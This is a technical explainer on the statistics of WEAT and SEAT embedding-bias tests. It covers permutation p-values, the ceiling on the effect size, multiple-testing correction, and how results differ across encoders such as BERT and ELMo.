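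WEFE, an open-source library that runs WEAT on word vectors, draws 10,000 arrangements by default to compute the p-value, uses a strict ">" and adds one. Its code draws the words with replacement, so an arrangement can include John twice and leave out Amy. This makes the test a bootstrap rather than a permutation test, though with eight words a side the distribution is only about 3% narrower. The library's two-sided option has a worse flaw, because it compares the absolute value of each shuffled statistic with the signed observed statistic. If the observed statistic is negative, every arrangement counts as a success and p is 1, so the option misses all the reverse associations that a two-sided test is meant to catch.

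| Implementation | Source of the p-value | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues | Normal curve fitted to 100,000 shuffles | No fixed limit |
| May and colleagues, up to nine items a side | Every equal split | 1 divided by the number of splits |
| May and colleagues, ten or more items a side | 99,999 random splits, plus one | 0.00001 |
| WEFE, default settings | 10,000 draws with replacement, plus one | About 0.0001 |

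### The ceiling on d

Unlike most effect sizes, d has a maximum. The standard deviation in its denominator covers both target sets together, so a wider gap between the sets increases the denominator as well as the numerator. The best case for d is when all the scores in X equal one value and all the scores in Y equal another, because any variation within a set adds to the denominator and nothing else. If the gap is g, every score then lies g/2 from the overall mean. The squared deviations of the 2n scores add up to 2n × g²/4. Caliskan and colleagues and May and colleagues both use the sample standard deviation, which divides this sum by 2n − 1 before taking the square root. Dividing g by the result gives

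$$d_{\max}=2\sqrt{\frac{2n-1}{2n}}$$

The effect size can be at most 1.83 with three items in each target set, 1.94 with eight and 1.99 with 64. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the maximum as 2.0, which is exact only for the population standard deviation, which divides by 2n. WEFE uses that version, so with eight words in each target set its effect sizes are about 3% larger than those from the original method on the same vectors.

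*Global Voices, Local Biases* calls the measure Cohen's d, but the usual Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups and has no upper limit. The two are close for modest effects. With eight items in each group, a WEAT d of 0.8 corresponds to an ordinary Cohen's d of 0.85. They differ much more near the upper limit of the WEAT d, where GloVe's score of 1.81 for careers and family corresponds to about 4.9. A drop in WEAT d from 1.8 to 1.6 is therefore a much bigger change in how far the groups overlap than a drop from 0.4 to 0.2.

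When each target set contains only one word, there is no variation within the sets, so the effect size d is always at its positive or negative maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "dog" and "cat" on the words "womanly" and "manly" and got an effect size of 2.0 from a test statistic of only 0.001. This criticism holds however the software treats ties.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, prove that d reaches its extremes only when the scores within each set are identical, and conclude that a low d does not guarantee a low bias. In their example, which uses BERT vectors for occupations, d was 1.73 for "footballer" and "bishop" against "hairdresser" and "sociologist". They report that d fell to about zero when they substituted more strongly stereotyped jobs. This result can't be right as described, because with two words in each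 set, d is at least 1 whenever both scores in X are above both scores in Y.

Raising one score can, however, widen the gap between the means and still lower d. If John's score in the worked example rose from 0.09 to 0.30, the gap between the men's and women's means would more than double, from 0.063 to 0.133. But d would fall from 1.26 to 1.08, because John's score would be far from Paul's and Mike's as well as from the women's. The p-value would stay at 0.10.

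## How large an effect must be to count as significant

In SEAT, the p-value depends almost entirely on the effect size, d, and the number of items in each target set, n. For example, a d of 0.5 gives a p-value of about 0.16 with eight items in each set and 0.002 with 64. A result can therefore be non-significant because the association is weak or because the sets are small, and a weak association can still be significant if the sets are large.

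### The threshold for d

The approximation p ≈ 1 − Φ(d√(n/2)) follows from how far apart two random halves of the same scores tend to be. Let S be the standard deviation of all 2n association scores, and suppose a shuffle assigns n of them at random to X. If the scores were drawn with replacement, the mean of X would have a variance of S²/n. But a shuffle draws half the pool without replacement, which halves the variance to S²/(2n).

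The remaining scores go into Y. If the mean of X is some distance above the overall mean, the mean of Y must be the same distance below it, so the gap between them is twice that distance. Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap})=4\times\frac{S^2}{2n}=\frac{2S^2}{n}$$

This result is exact. In the earlier example with three names a side, S² is 0.00251, so the formula gives a variance of 0.00167. The 20 statistics in that example have the same variance once each is divided by three to turn the sums into means.

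Dividing the observed gap by its standard deviation under shuffling gives a z-score:

$$z=\frac{\text{gap}}{S\sqrt{2/n}}=d\sqrt{n/2}$$

The only approximation is using a normal curve to convert z to p. A one-sided p below 0.01 requires z above 2.33, so d must be above 2.33√(2/n).

May and colleagues starred every effect with p below 0.01, so their published results provide a check. The last two columns of this table give the smallest starred d and the largest unstarred d in their main results.

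| Items a side | d needed for p < 0.05 | d needed for p < 0.01 | Smallest d with a star | Largest d without a star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 120 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.52 | −0.07 |
| 256 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The formula correctly predicts the presence or absence of a star for all 84 effect sizes in these tests. It is slightly too strict for the shortest lists. With eight items in each list and roughly normal scores, the exact threshold is closer to 1.11, which is also consistent with the stars.

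Rearranging the formula gives the number of items a test needs. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. To reach p < 0.01, a test needs 17 items per side for a d of 0.8, 44 for a d of 0.5 and 271 for a d of 0.2, so a test with eight names per side is too small to reach that level with any of these effect sizes.

Some researchers use p as a second measure of how strong a stereotype is. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) interprets a WEAT p-value of 0 as perfect separation of the two target sets, and 0.5 as no separation. Using p this way is reasonable for comparing two models on one test, although p then adds little information beyond d. It doesn't work for comparing tests of different sizes, because the same d gives different p-values.

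### Are short tests too weak or too lenient?

A test with a short list of names can easily miss a real association. Suppose the names are a random sample from a large population of names in which the true d is 0.8. With eight names on each side, the test would give p < 0.05 only about half the time, and p < 0.01 a little under a quarter of the time.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of permutation tests in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*. Using word vectors trained on Wikipedia, they measured how much closer each occupation in a list was to eight female terms than to eight male terms, then shuffled the sixteen gender terms to get p-values. After they corrected for the number of occupations, only the two with the strongest female association were significant. When they instead tested how often each occupation occurred near the gender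 terms in the text, most of the occupations were significant.

Valentini and colleagues conclude that shuffling short lists lacks power, the ability to detect a real effect. The arithmetic above supports them, but their comparison exaggerates the problem because the two tests measure different things. The counting test measures whether "nurse" occurs more often near these eight female terms than near these eight male terms, so every occurrence in Wikipedia adds evidence. The permutation test measures whether female terms differ from male terms more generally, and because it has only eight examples of each, it needs more words rather than more text.

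Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, make nearly the opposite criticism, that WEAT finds bias too easily. They simulated an unbiased model by drawing every cosine from the same normal distribution, with eight words in each of the four sets. They picked out one unusual sample with a d of 1.27 and a low p-value, even though a plot of its cosines showed no clear pattern. They report that about 38% of 10,000 unbiased samples had a d at least as extreme.

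That figure can't be right for the simulation Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak describe. All sixteen target words have scores from the same distribution, so the labels are exchangeable and the permutation test is valid. The formula gives about a 1% chance of a d beyond 1.27 in either direction. They also ran t-tests on the individual cosines and got higher p-values, 0.02 for set A and 0.22 for set B. But WEAT combines the two differences, and testing them separately makes the combined effect harder to detect.

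Their objection to averaging is stronger. WEAT and SEAT average the cosines over the attribute words before the test, and the test does not shuffle those words. The p-value therefore does not show whether a different list of career words would produce the same result. Averaging also removes much of the variation among individual cosines, which makes d larger. In the simulated sample, the gap between the two groups was only about 0.05, while the individual cosines had a standard deviation of 0.08. A d of 1.27 is compatible with heavily overlapping cosines.

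### The smallest p-value a test can give

The lowest p-value a test can give is 1 divided by the number of splits, which was 1/20 in the example with three names a side. With six words a side there are 924 splits, so the minimum is about 0.0011. With eight there are 12,870, and the minimum is about 0.00008. With four there are only 70, and the minimum is about 0.014, so no association, however strong, could be significant at 0.01.

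*Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022), a comparison of several tests based on WEAT, states that each concept needs at least eight words for statistical significance. The number of possible splits doesn't support this cut-off. Five words per concept can give a p-value of 0.004 if the groups separate perfectly, and Caliskan's team reported a p-value of 10⁻² for their disease test, which has six words per concept. Going from six words to eight does make significance easier to reach, because it lowers the d needed for p < 0.01 from about 1.34 to 1.16.

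*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) used a version of WEAT's permutation test to check whether certain directions in a language model's internal vectors form two clusters. There were only 21 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, and every model gave that value. A second test had three possible labellings and gave 1/3 for every model. The researchers conclude that these p-values "should not be read as evidence". This is clearly correct for 1/3, but 1/21 is still weak evidence, since a random labelling would produce the greatest separation only one time in 21.

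Running more random shuffles lowers the minimum p-value set by sampling, but lowering the minimum set by the number of possible splits requires more items. For tests with few possible rearrangements, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) set a minimum effect size in advance and used the p-value only as supporting evidence. The same rule would be sensible for short WEAT lists.

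### Correcting for hundreds of tests

The threshold for significance matters most when researchers run many tests. May and colleagues' supplement describes 14 model variants, including four versions of BERT, and their repository lists 46 tests. Running every test on every variant gives 644 results, and about six of them would have p < 0.01 by chance even if none of the variants had any of the associations.

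May and colleagues dealt with this by applying the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm in the whole set to 1%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.01 divided by the number of results. If it passes, the second-smallest faces a slightly easier limit, 0.01 divided by the number of results minus one, and so on. At the first failure the procedure stops, and all the remaining results fail as well. An invented example with five results shows the steps:

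| Rank | p-value | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.01 / 5 = 0.0020 | Significant |
| 2 | 0.0022 | 0.01 / 4 = 0.0025 | Significant |
| 3 | 0.0040 | 0.01 / 3 = 0.0033 | Not significant, so the procedure stops |
| 4 | 0.0080 | Not reached | Not significant |
| 5 | 0.2000 | Not reached | Not significant |

The third and fourth results would have been significant at 0.01 if tested alone. The plain Bonferroni correction would apply the first limit, 0.0020, to every result, and the second would not be significant either.

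With 644 results, the first significance limit is 0.01/644, or about 0.000016. A test with eight words a side can't produce a p-value below about 0.00008, which is five times that limit. The limit rises as results pass, but it would not reach 0.00008 until 516 other results had passed. An eight-word test therefore has almost no chance of being significant after the correction, whatever the encoder has learned.

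This explains two seemingly odd results for the encoder GenSen on test 6, which measures the association between gender and careers. The single-word version gave a d of 1.84, close to the maximum of 1.94, but was not significant after the correction. The sentence version gave a smaller d, 1.63, but remained significant because, with 64 sentences per side, the software could return a p-value of 0.00001, just below the first limit.

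Whether a result stays significant after the correction also depends on how many other results the researchers include. With more than 1,000, the first limit would be below 0.00001, the smallest p-value the software can produce, so every result would fail. Husse and Spitz left out the correction when they repeated some of these tests, because other studies had not used it. They say this is why some of their results differ in significance from the original ones. A reader comparing stars across papers needs to check which correction, if any, each paper used.

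### Eight sentences about one name

GenSen's two results on test 6 use the same sixteen names, but the sentence templates lowered the d needed for p < 0.01 from 1.16 to 0.41. That lower threshold is correct only if each sentence is independent evidence about men or women. Eight sentences about Adam measure that name's associations more precisely, but they can't substitute for data on seven other men's names. Statisticians call this a unit-of-analysis problem, because the test treats each sentence as a separate observation although the claim is about names.

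The earlier example used identical scores, but the problem remains when scores vary. Suppose a test with eight names per side has a d of 0.80, so z is 1.6 and p is about 0.055. The tester then puts each name into eight templates, which leave each name's average score unchanged but add as much variance as there already is between names. The total variance doubles, so d falls to 0.80/√2, or 0.57. But n is now 64, which raises z to 3.2 and lowers p to about 0.0007. The p-value is about 80 times smaller, even though d has fallen and the test has no new names.

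Researchers in language processing recognised the problem long before SEAT. *An Empirical Comparison of Probability Models for Dependency Grammar* compared programs that analyse sentence structure, using 400 test sentences with 7,446 words. Errors tended to cluster within sentences, so the significance test swapped two programs' results for whole sentences instead of single words. If one badly analysed sentence accounted for the whole difference between the programs, a random swap would match that difference half the time, and the result would not be significant.

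*More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* illustrates the same point with coins. Five independent flips of a fair coin have a 1 in 32 chance of all landing heads. If the flips tend to match, that chance is higher, and if they always match, it is 1 in 2.

A standard formula estimates the effective number of sentences, which is how many independent sentences would contain the same information. It divides the number of sentences by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sentences per name and ρ is the share of the variance in scores due to differences between names. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence the judgments of language models, applied it to 8,387 scores from 63 items. Although ρ was only 0.066, each item had about 133 scores, so the effective number was only about 870.

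The next table applies the formula to a SEAT test with eight names and 64 sentences on each side. The last column estimates how often the ordinary test would give p < 0.01 if men's and women's names did not differ in general. This estimate treats the variance within each name as independent noise.

| Share of variance between names (ρ) | Effective number of sentences a side | False alarms at p < 0.01 |
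|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 38 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 23 | 8% |
| 0.50 | 14 | 14% |
| 1 | 8 | 21% |

Even a modest similarity between sentences about the same name makes the test several times too lenient, and the problem gets worse with more sentences. Besides using templates, Husse and Spitz ran SEAT on Reddit comments, with 1,000 sentences for each word. If each sentence counts as a separate item, a test with eight names has 8,000 items per side, and a d of 0.04 is enough for p < 0.01.

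Husse and Spitz found that Reddit comments produced more significant results than templates did, although the templates tended to give larger effects. They suggest that natural text makes subtle biases easier to detect. However, the larger number of Reddit sentences could alone produce this pattern, and their comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Shuffling names instead of sentences

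To shuffle whole names, the tester first averages the association scores of each name's eight sentences to get one score per name. The permutation test then splits the sixteen names into two groups of eight in all 12,870 possible ways and compares the observed gap with the gaps from the other splits. Averaging doesn't change the observed gap here, because every name has the same number of sentences. When some target words have more templates than others, averaging gives each word equal weight. In the example above, shuffling whole names brings the p-value back to about 0.055.

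Two recent studies of language models use the same approach. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested how a model represents demographic identity, using 12 pairs of personas and 20 questions per pair. It calculated p-values from the 12 pairs instead of the 240 items, because items with the same persona share its peculiarities.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured how much the choice of unit can matter. They asked language models to play shoppers who saw a message about a product and said whether they would buy it, with each message reworded several ways. To create a comparison with no real difference, they split 50 rewordings of one message about sneakers into two groups. Two standard tests that treated the shoppers as independent found a significant difference at the 0.05 level more than 80% of the time in the worst cases. But the shoppers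 had all seen the same rewordings, which tended to push their answers in the same direction. A permutation test that swapped the labels of whole rewordings kept false positives at or below the intended rate.

With five rewordings, that test also can't give an exact two-sided p-value below 0.0625, because there are only 32 combinations of swapped and unswapped labels. Helm and Priebe found the test somewhat too conservative with so few rewordings, and they recommend using a limited budget for more rewordings rather than repeated answers to the same ones. In SEAT, the labels "male" and "female" belong to the names, so the equivalent advice is to add names.

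Some of the results from May and colleagues would still have p < 0.01 if names were shuffled instead of sentences. The average scores of names vary no more than the scores of individual sentences, apart from a small correction, so d computed from the averages is at least about as large as d computed from the sentences. With eight names a side, any sentence-level d above roughly 1.2 would therefore meet that threshold. The three largest effects on the sentence version of test 6 range from 1.63 to 1.74, so they would meet it, but they would no longer pass the Holm–Bonferroni correction because the smallest possible p-value would again be 0.00008.

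Smaller effects are less secure. On the bleached test of competence, the encoder InferSent had a d of 0.57 with 64 sentences on each side, and the result was marked with a star. It would keep the star only if differences between names accounted for less than about a quarter of the variance in the scores. For GenSen, which had a d of 0.83 on the same test, the limit is about half. May and colleagues' results file contains the effect sizes, p-values and set sizes but not the scores of individual sentences, so checking these results would require running the encoders again.

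Shuffling names also treats the eight templates as fixed, so it doesn't show whether an association would appear in other sentences. Repeating the test separately for each template would give some indication of this. Adding templates can make each name's average more precise, but it can't make up for having too few names. For p < 0.01, the d calculated from these averages must reach 0.50 with 44 names a side and about 1.16 with eight a side, however many templates the tester adds.

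## What the first study found in seven encoders

On the sentence version of the career test, May and colleagues got an effect size of 1.74 for CBoW, which averages GloVe vectors, and 0.08 for BERT. Many of their other results were similar, with numerous stereotyped associations in the simpler encoders and few in ELMo, GPT and BERT. May and colleagues warned against concluding that the newest language models were the least biased, partly because some results looked inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency probably came from a bug. Husse and Spitz found in 2022 that the original code had given ELMo individual characters instead of words, so the study's ELMo results are unreliable.

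### Many associations in some encoders, few in others

In the table, the first number in each pair is the effect size for single words, and the second is the effect size for bleached sentences. The double bind rows have a third number for the unbleached sentences about engineers. One star means p < 0.01, and two stars mean the result remained significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction. USE is the Universal Sentence Encoder.

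| Test | CBoW | InferSent | GenSen | USE | ELMo (faulty) | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: flowers / insects | 1.50** / 1.56** | 1.56** / 1.65** | 1.24** / 1.22** | 1.38** / 1.38** | −0.03 / 0.42** | 0.20 / 0.81** | 0.22 / 0.62** |
| 3: names by race, pleasantness | 1.41** / 0.52** | 1.33** / 1.07** | 1.32** / 0.97** | 0.52 / 0.32* | −0.40 / −0.38 | 0.60* / 0.19 | −0.11 / 0.05 |
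| 6: names by gender, career | 1.81* / 1.74** | 1.78* / 1.69** | 1.84* / 1.63** | 0.02 / 0.83** | −0.45 / −0.38 | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Angry Black woman | 1.10* / 0.62** | 1.18* / 0.98** | 1.57** / 1.05** | −0.39 / −0.19 | 0.53 / 0.52* | 0.08 / −0.07 | −0.32 / −0.17 |
| Competence (double bind) | 1.62* / 0.79** / 0.84 | 1.09 / 0.57* / 1.42* | 1.49* / 0.83** / 1.03 | 1.51* / 0.25 / 0.71 | −0.35 / −0.15 / 0.20 | −0.28 / 0.10 / 0.71 | −0.81 / 0.39 / 1.17* |
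| Likability (double bind) | 1.29* / 0.69* / 0.51 | 0.65 / 0.37 / 1.33* | 1.31* / 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.32 / 0.48 | −0.60 / −0.45 / −0.90 | 0.91 / −0.20 / −0.87 | −0.55 / −0.35 / 0.99 |

Each encoder has 14 results. At the 0.01 level, 12 are significant for CBoW, 11 each for InferSent and GenSen, five for USE, and two each for ELMo, GPT and BERT. After the correction, ELMo, GPT and BERT each have only one significant result, the association of flowers with pleasantness. May and colleagues also ran versions with group terms such as "woman" in place of given names and found significant associations less often.

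The age of the encoders doesn't explain this split very well, since GenSen, USE, ELMo, GPT and BERT all date from 2018. Their training may matter more. InferSent, GenSen and USE were trained partly to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task that relies on vectors for whole sentences. ELMo and GPT were trained to predict words, and BERT was trained mainly to fill in missing ones. That training doesn't require the cosine between two sentence vectors to reflect how similar the sentences are in meaning.

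The flower test works as a control because English text almost certainly links flowers with pleasantness more than it does insects. On single words, the effect was only 0.20 for GPT and 0.22 for BERT, and neither was significant with 25 words a side. Both models showed the association in sentences, though. A low score for BERT can therefore result from the tester's choice of vector, not only from what the model has learned.

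The evidence for the double bind was weaker than for the other stereotypes. After the correction, only CBoW and GenSen had significant results, both on the bleached test of competence. May and colleagues concluded that these encoders associate women with incompetence regardless of context. But the engineer tests have just eight sentences a side, so their results had almost no chance of staying significant after the correction. Before the correction, InferSent had large, significant effects on both engineer tests, and BERT had one on the competence version. BERT's effect of 0.39 on the bleached version was just short of the 0.41 needed for p < 0.01. The results don't rule out an effect of context.

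### Larger effects for words, more significant results for sentences

Sentence tests were significant more often than word tests, although the word tests tended to give larger effects. For CBoW, InferSent and GenSen, the word effect was larger in 16 of 18 comparisons.

| Type of test | Results | p < 0.01 | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 42 | 19 | 8 |
| Bleached sentences | 42 | 23 | 19 |
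| Unbleached sentences | 14 | 3 | 0 |

The templates explain both parts of this pattern. They lower d by adding variation among sentences about the same name, but they also multiply the number of items by eight. A sentence test of names therefore gives a lower p-value than the word test unless d falls to about 35% of its word-test value. In CBoW's race test, d fell to 37%, from 1.41 to 0.52, and z hardly changed (5.6 for words and 5.9 for sentences).

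Bleached sentences gave more significant results than words, but most of the difference appears only after the correction, which removed 11 of the 19 significant results for words and only four of the 23 for bleached sentences. Because the extra sentences repeat the same names, the higher count is poor evidence that sentences reveal stereotypes better than words do.

### The ELMo anomaly and the coding error

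Tests 3, 4 and 5 all compare European American and African American names on pleasant and unpleasant words, but the word sets shrink from one test to the next. Smaller sets give a test less power, so May and colleagues expected the p-values to rise. CBoW's p-values on sentences did rise, from 10⁻⁵ in tests 3 and 4 to 10⁻² in test 5. ELMo's fell, from 1 to 0.97 to 10⁻⁴ on sentences and from 0.95 to 0.45 to 0.08 on words. May and colleagues inferred that ELMo gives very different vectors to words with similar meanings, in which case a list of pleasant words would not represent a single concept.

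The expectation of rising p-values assumes that the effect is positive and about the same size in all three tests. Tan and Celis, who used the same code, published the effect sizes:

| Test | Names a side | Words in each attribute list | Sentences a side | ELMo's d | p in the first study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 25 | 256 | −0.38 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 128 | −0.23 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 128 | 0.49 | 10⁻⁴ |

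The formula that links d to p gives almost exactly these p-values, so the permutation test was working normally. When d is negative, a smaller sample moves the one-sided p-value down towards 0.5. The odd result is that d changes sign between tests 4 and 5. Both tests use the same names, so the change must come from the shorter lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

Husse and Spitz found the likely reason in the code. The function that computes ELMo vectors takes a list of words, but the original program passed it the whole sentence as a single string, so it treated each character as a word. For "This is Adam", ELMo received "T", "h", "i", "s" and so on, and the sentence vector combined the vectors of those characters. Words with similar meanings usually have different spellings, which would explain why they got different vectors.

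With the error fixed, ELMo's score rose from −0.38 to 1.38 on the career test, from −0.38 to 0.37 on the race test, and from 0.42 to 1.18 on the flower test. All eight associations that Husse and Spitz tested in ELMo were significant at 0.01, without a correction for multiple tests. They also used slightly different templates, but they attribute the changes to the bug. ELMo therefore belongs with the encoders that show many associations, leaving only GPT and BERT with few. Husse and Spitz did not rerun tests 4 and 5, so nobody has shown directly that the anomaly disappears. However, the original figures are no longer evidence about ELMo.

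The error also affected later work by Tan and Celis, whose code contained the same bug. They found significant associations in only 8% of their ELMo tests, compared with 58% for CBoW. They reasonably suggested that ELMo might lose stereotypes when it builds vectors for unfamiliar names from their characters.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, introduced Sent-Debias and tested it on ELMo as well as BERT. Their six ELMo scores before debiasing match those of Tan and Celis to within 0.01, so they very probably come from the same faulty code. If so, their ELMo evaluation measured the debiasing of character vectors. May and colleagues don't mention the error in the instructions for their code, so anyone reusing the code for ELMo should check what it passes to the model.

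### Two similar tests with different results

The other anomaly doesn't depend on ELMo. Test 7 measures whether an encoder associates mathematics with male terms and the arts with female terms, and test 8 does the same with science in place of mathematics. The two tests' word sets are the same size and share many words, so an encoder that links mathematics with men should usually link science with men too. The p-values below are for the sentence versions in the first study, and the effect sizes are from Tan and Celis, who did not test GenSen.

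| Encoder | p, mathematics | p, science | d in the later run, mathematics | d in the later run, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| BERT-large, cased | 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 | −0.33 | −0.16 |
| GenSen | 0.12 | 10⁻³ | not tested | not tested |
| GPT | 0.89 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Two results can have very different p-values without conflicting. GenSen's p-values correspond to z-scores of about 1.2 and 3.1. If the tests were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a gap of 1.9 could easily be chance. The gaps for BERT (at least 3.2) and GPT (about 5) are harder to attribute to chance. Using several sentences about the same word exaggerates these gaps, but the two tests also share words, which should make their results more similar than those of independent tests.

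GPT's discrepancy vanished in the later run, which used a different implementation of the model. BERT's results also changed, and neither effect was significant. But the disagreement reappeared in a smaller, uncased version of BERT, for which Meade and colleagues got −0.12 for mathematics and a significant 0.78 for science, the opposite of the first study's pattern. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) gives twelve sets of results for this smaller model at different layers. Mathematics alone is significant in two, science alone in five, both in three and neither in two.

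This doubt about SEAT therefore remains after the discovery of the bug, at least for BERT. A significant result on mathematics is weak evidence about science, let alone about gender stereotypes in general. The explanation is less clear. May and colleagues suggested that the templates might carry unintended meaning, and that cosine might be a poor measure of similarity for these encoders, which would also explain the odd results on single words. The single-word anomaly they describe in most detail was ELMo's, which no longer counts, but GPT and BERT also failed to show the flower association on single words, which still suggests that cosine is part of the problem.

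### Whether a null result can show the absence of bias

May and colleagues state that SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence". Their main argument is that the encoders were trained on ordinary text with nothing designed to control bias, so it would be surprising if they had learned no stereotypes. This is a good reason to distrust a null result for the original BERT, but a weaker one for a debiased model, because somebody has tried to remove the association.

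Other arguments for the rule apply to debiased models too. *The SAME score* (2022) proves that d can be zero even when the vectors are associated with the attributes. For example, suppose X contains one job with a gender association score of 0.3 and another with −0.3, and Y contains two jobs with the same scores. The means are equal, so d is zero, although all four jobs have a gender association. Zero is the right answer if the tester wants to know whether X and Y differ on average, but it doesn't show that the individual words are neutral.

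Meade and colleagues found no significant result for the original GPT-2 on any of six SEAT gender tests, and its average absolute effect size was only 0.113. They took this as a reason to doubt SEAT rather than as evidence that GPT-2 was unbiased. That reasoning would be circular without other evidence of bias, but they also had results from StereoSet, a benchmark that compares the probabilities a model gives to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped wordings. GPT-2 favoured the gender stereotype 62.65% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Both results can be correct, because StereoSet measures word probabilities and SEAT measures vectors. A null result on SEAT therefore doesn't rule out other kinds of bias.

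Yarrabelly and colleagues' argument that SEAT is ineffective for BERT is weaker. It is based partly on nonsignificant results in four of six tests on their debiased model, which successful debiasing would also produce.

A null result can carry information, so the rule is too strong if it means otherwise. BERT scored 0.05 on the race test, which had 32 names a side. If we count names instead of sentences, a rough 95% interval extends about 0.5 in either direction. For these names and this measure, that is evidence against an association as strong as GloVe's 1.41. The career test had only eight names a side, so its interval extends about 1.0 in either direction, and BERT's 0.08 is compatible with a large association. The interval for the race test also understates the uncertainty, because it allows for the choice of names but not for differences between runs of the experiment. Tan and Celis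 got 1.04 for BERT-large on the same test.

Many researchers who evaluate debiasing nevertheless treat a score near zero as success. According to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), WEAT began as an indicator that bias was present and became a predictor of bias through "a somewhat muddy logical journey". Liang and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the test cannot show that bias is absent, but in their results table they treat scores closer to zero as less biased. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) ranks methods the same way and reports that its own method reduces BERT's average gender score from 0.621 to 0.183.

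The other half of the rule, that SEAT can detect bias when it is present, also needs a qualification. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT systematically overestimates associations, though their clearest examples use only one word in each set. The faulty ELMo results are a more direct warning. Even with vectors built from single characters, the flower test gave a significant result that survived the correction, and the angry Black woman test gave p < 0.01. The character vectors did differ between the groups of sentences, but the difference could have come from spelling, and a significant p-value doesn't distinguish that from a learned link between Black women and anger.

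## How the vector, the model version and the random seed change the result

May and colleagues gave BERT a score of 0.08 on SEAT-6, the sentence version of the career test. Other teams ran the same test on BERT and got scores from −0.74 to 1.05. The p-values in this table are approximate and assume 64 sentences on each side. A p-value near 1 means the association is reversed, with women's names closer to careers.

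| Study | Version of BERT | Sentence vector | d | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husse and Spitz | Base, cased | [CLS] | 1.05 | below 0.00001 |
| Meade and colleagues | Base, uncased | Not given with the score | 0.93 | below 0.00001 |
| Liang and colleagues | Base, uncased | Not given with the score | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| May and colleagues, main results | Large, cased | [CLS] | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| May and colleagues, as quoted by Husse and Spitz | Probably base, cased | [CLS] | −0.34 | 0.97 |
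| Tan and Celis | Large, cased | [CLS] | −0.57 | 0.999 |
| Tan and Celis | Base, cased | [CLS] | −0.74 | above 0.9999 |

Some of this spread may reflect real differences between networks. The large version has more layers and longer vectors than the base version. The uncased version converts all text to lower case, so "Bill", one of the eight male names, becomes the same token as the common noun "bill".

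But three of the scores (−0.74, −0.34 and 1.05) appear to come from the same version of BERT with the same [CLS] vector. Husse and Spitz say their BERT results differ slightly from the original ones, and suggest that the likely reasons are their cleaned-up templates and variations in the model. But a change from −0.34 to 1.05 reverses the conclusion, so it is not slight. Running the old and new templates through the same software would show how much of the difference comes from the templates.

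The two scores for the uncased base version also differ by a factor of two. Meade and colleagues average BERT's token vectors when they fit two of their debiasing methods. If they did the same for SEAT and Liang's team used [CLS], the difference in pooling could explain the gap, but this is a guess.

Tan and Celis note that none of their negative effects is significant, but their test is one-sided and could not have found a negative effect significant. If the target sets were exchanged, the effect of −0.74 would have a p-value of about 0.00001, but the evidence would be much weaker if the test shuffled whole names instead of sentences.

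A BERT score copied from another paper is a poor baseline for a modified model. A fair comparison requires running the original and the modified model through the same code, with the same sentences and the same type of vector.

### Whole sentences and single words

Tan and Celis compared three kinds of vector by running 92 tests on each contextual model: 28 on vectors of isolated words, 32 on whole-sentence vectors and 32 on the vector of the inserted word within its sentence. The table gives the share of tests with a significant stereotyped association (p < 0.01), with all three kinds of vector combined. The intersectional tests concern groups defined by both race and gender, such as African American women.

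| Model | Gender (34 tests) | Race (31) | Intersectional (21) | Disability and age (6) | All (92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, cased | 32% | 58% | 71% | 0% | 48% |
| BERT-large, cased | 12% | 58% | 38% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT | 35% | 39% | 33% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 24% | 42% | 29% | 33% | 32% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 15% | 42% | 10% | 17% | 23% |

(The running text of their paper swaps the overall shares for the two BERT models, but the breakdown by category agrees with the figures here.)

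Tan and Celis conclude that racial bias is more severe than gender bias in these models. Part of the difference comes from the size of the tests. The main race test, with 256 sentences per side, needs a d of only 0.21 for significance, while a gender test with 64 needs 0.41. In the smaller GPT-2, a d of 0.38 on a race test was significant, but a d of 0.39 on the career test was not. This objection matters less for BERT-base, because most of its race effects are large.

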